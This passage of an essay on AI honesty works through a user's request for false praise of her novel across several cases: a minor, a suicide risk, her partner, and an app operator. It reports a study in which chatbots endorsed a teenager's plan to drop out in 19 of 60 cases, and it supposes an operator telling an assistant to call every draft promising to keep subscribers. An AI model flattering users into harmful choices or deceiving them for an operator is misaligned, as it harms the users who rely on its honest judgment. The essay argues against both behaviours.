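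**If she is a minor.** Suppose Hannah is 15 and wants to leave school to write. She can enjoy a game with an adoring editor, but she can't authorize months of praise that she will mistake for an honest opinion. The assistant should encourage her truthfully, tell her that the book is a bad reason to leave school, and suggest that she talk to a parent or teacher. Chatbots don't reliably do this. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a researcher posing as a troubled teenager pressed ten chatbots to endorse six bad ideas, including dropping out of high school. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of the 60 cases.

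Suppose she writes one night that the book is the only thing keeping her alive. Her permission was meant to get her past discouragement, so it gives the assistant little guidance about a risk of suicide. That night, the assistant should help her reach someone who can keep her safe, and it should urge her not to resign yet. It can do both without criticizing the plot or telling her a new lie. It can wait until she is safe to tell her about the arrangement, unless she is about to act on the praise before then.

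Suppose Hannah's partner, Joe, asks the assistant whether her novel is good enough for him to take on extra shifts while she writes. Hannah can give up her own claim to the truth but not Joe's, so the assistant must not tell him that the drafts are promising. It doesn't have to reveal her private request. It can decline to give an opinion on her work and suggest that he talk to her. If Hannah mentions that Joe is already working nights because of the assistant's praise, it should tell her that the praise was never meant to guide that kind of decision.

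**Deception set by the operator.** An operator is a business that builds a product on a developer's AI model. Suppose Hannah uses a writing app whose operator has told the assistant to call every draft promising, because encouraged customers renew their subscriptions. Hannah hasn't agreed to be deceived, even if the terms of service mention "supportive feedback". Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn it against their interests. OpenAI gives developers' instructions more authority than users', but this determines which instructions the model follows and doesn't entitle a developer to waive Hannah's claim to an honest answer. The operator could instead offer false encouragement as a clearly described setting that Hannah can choose to turn on.
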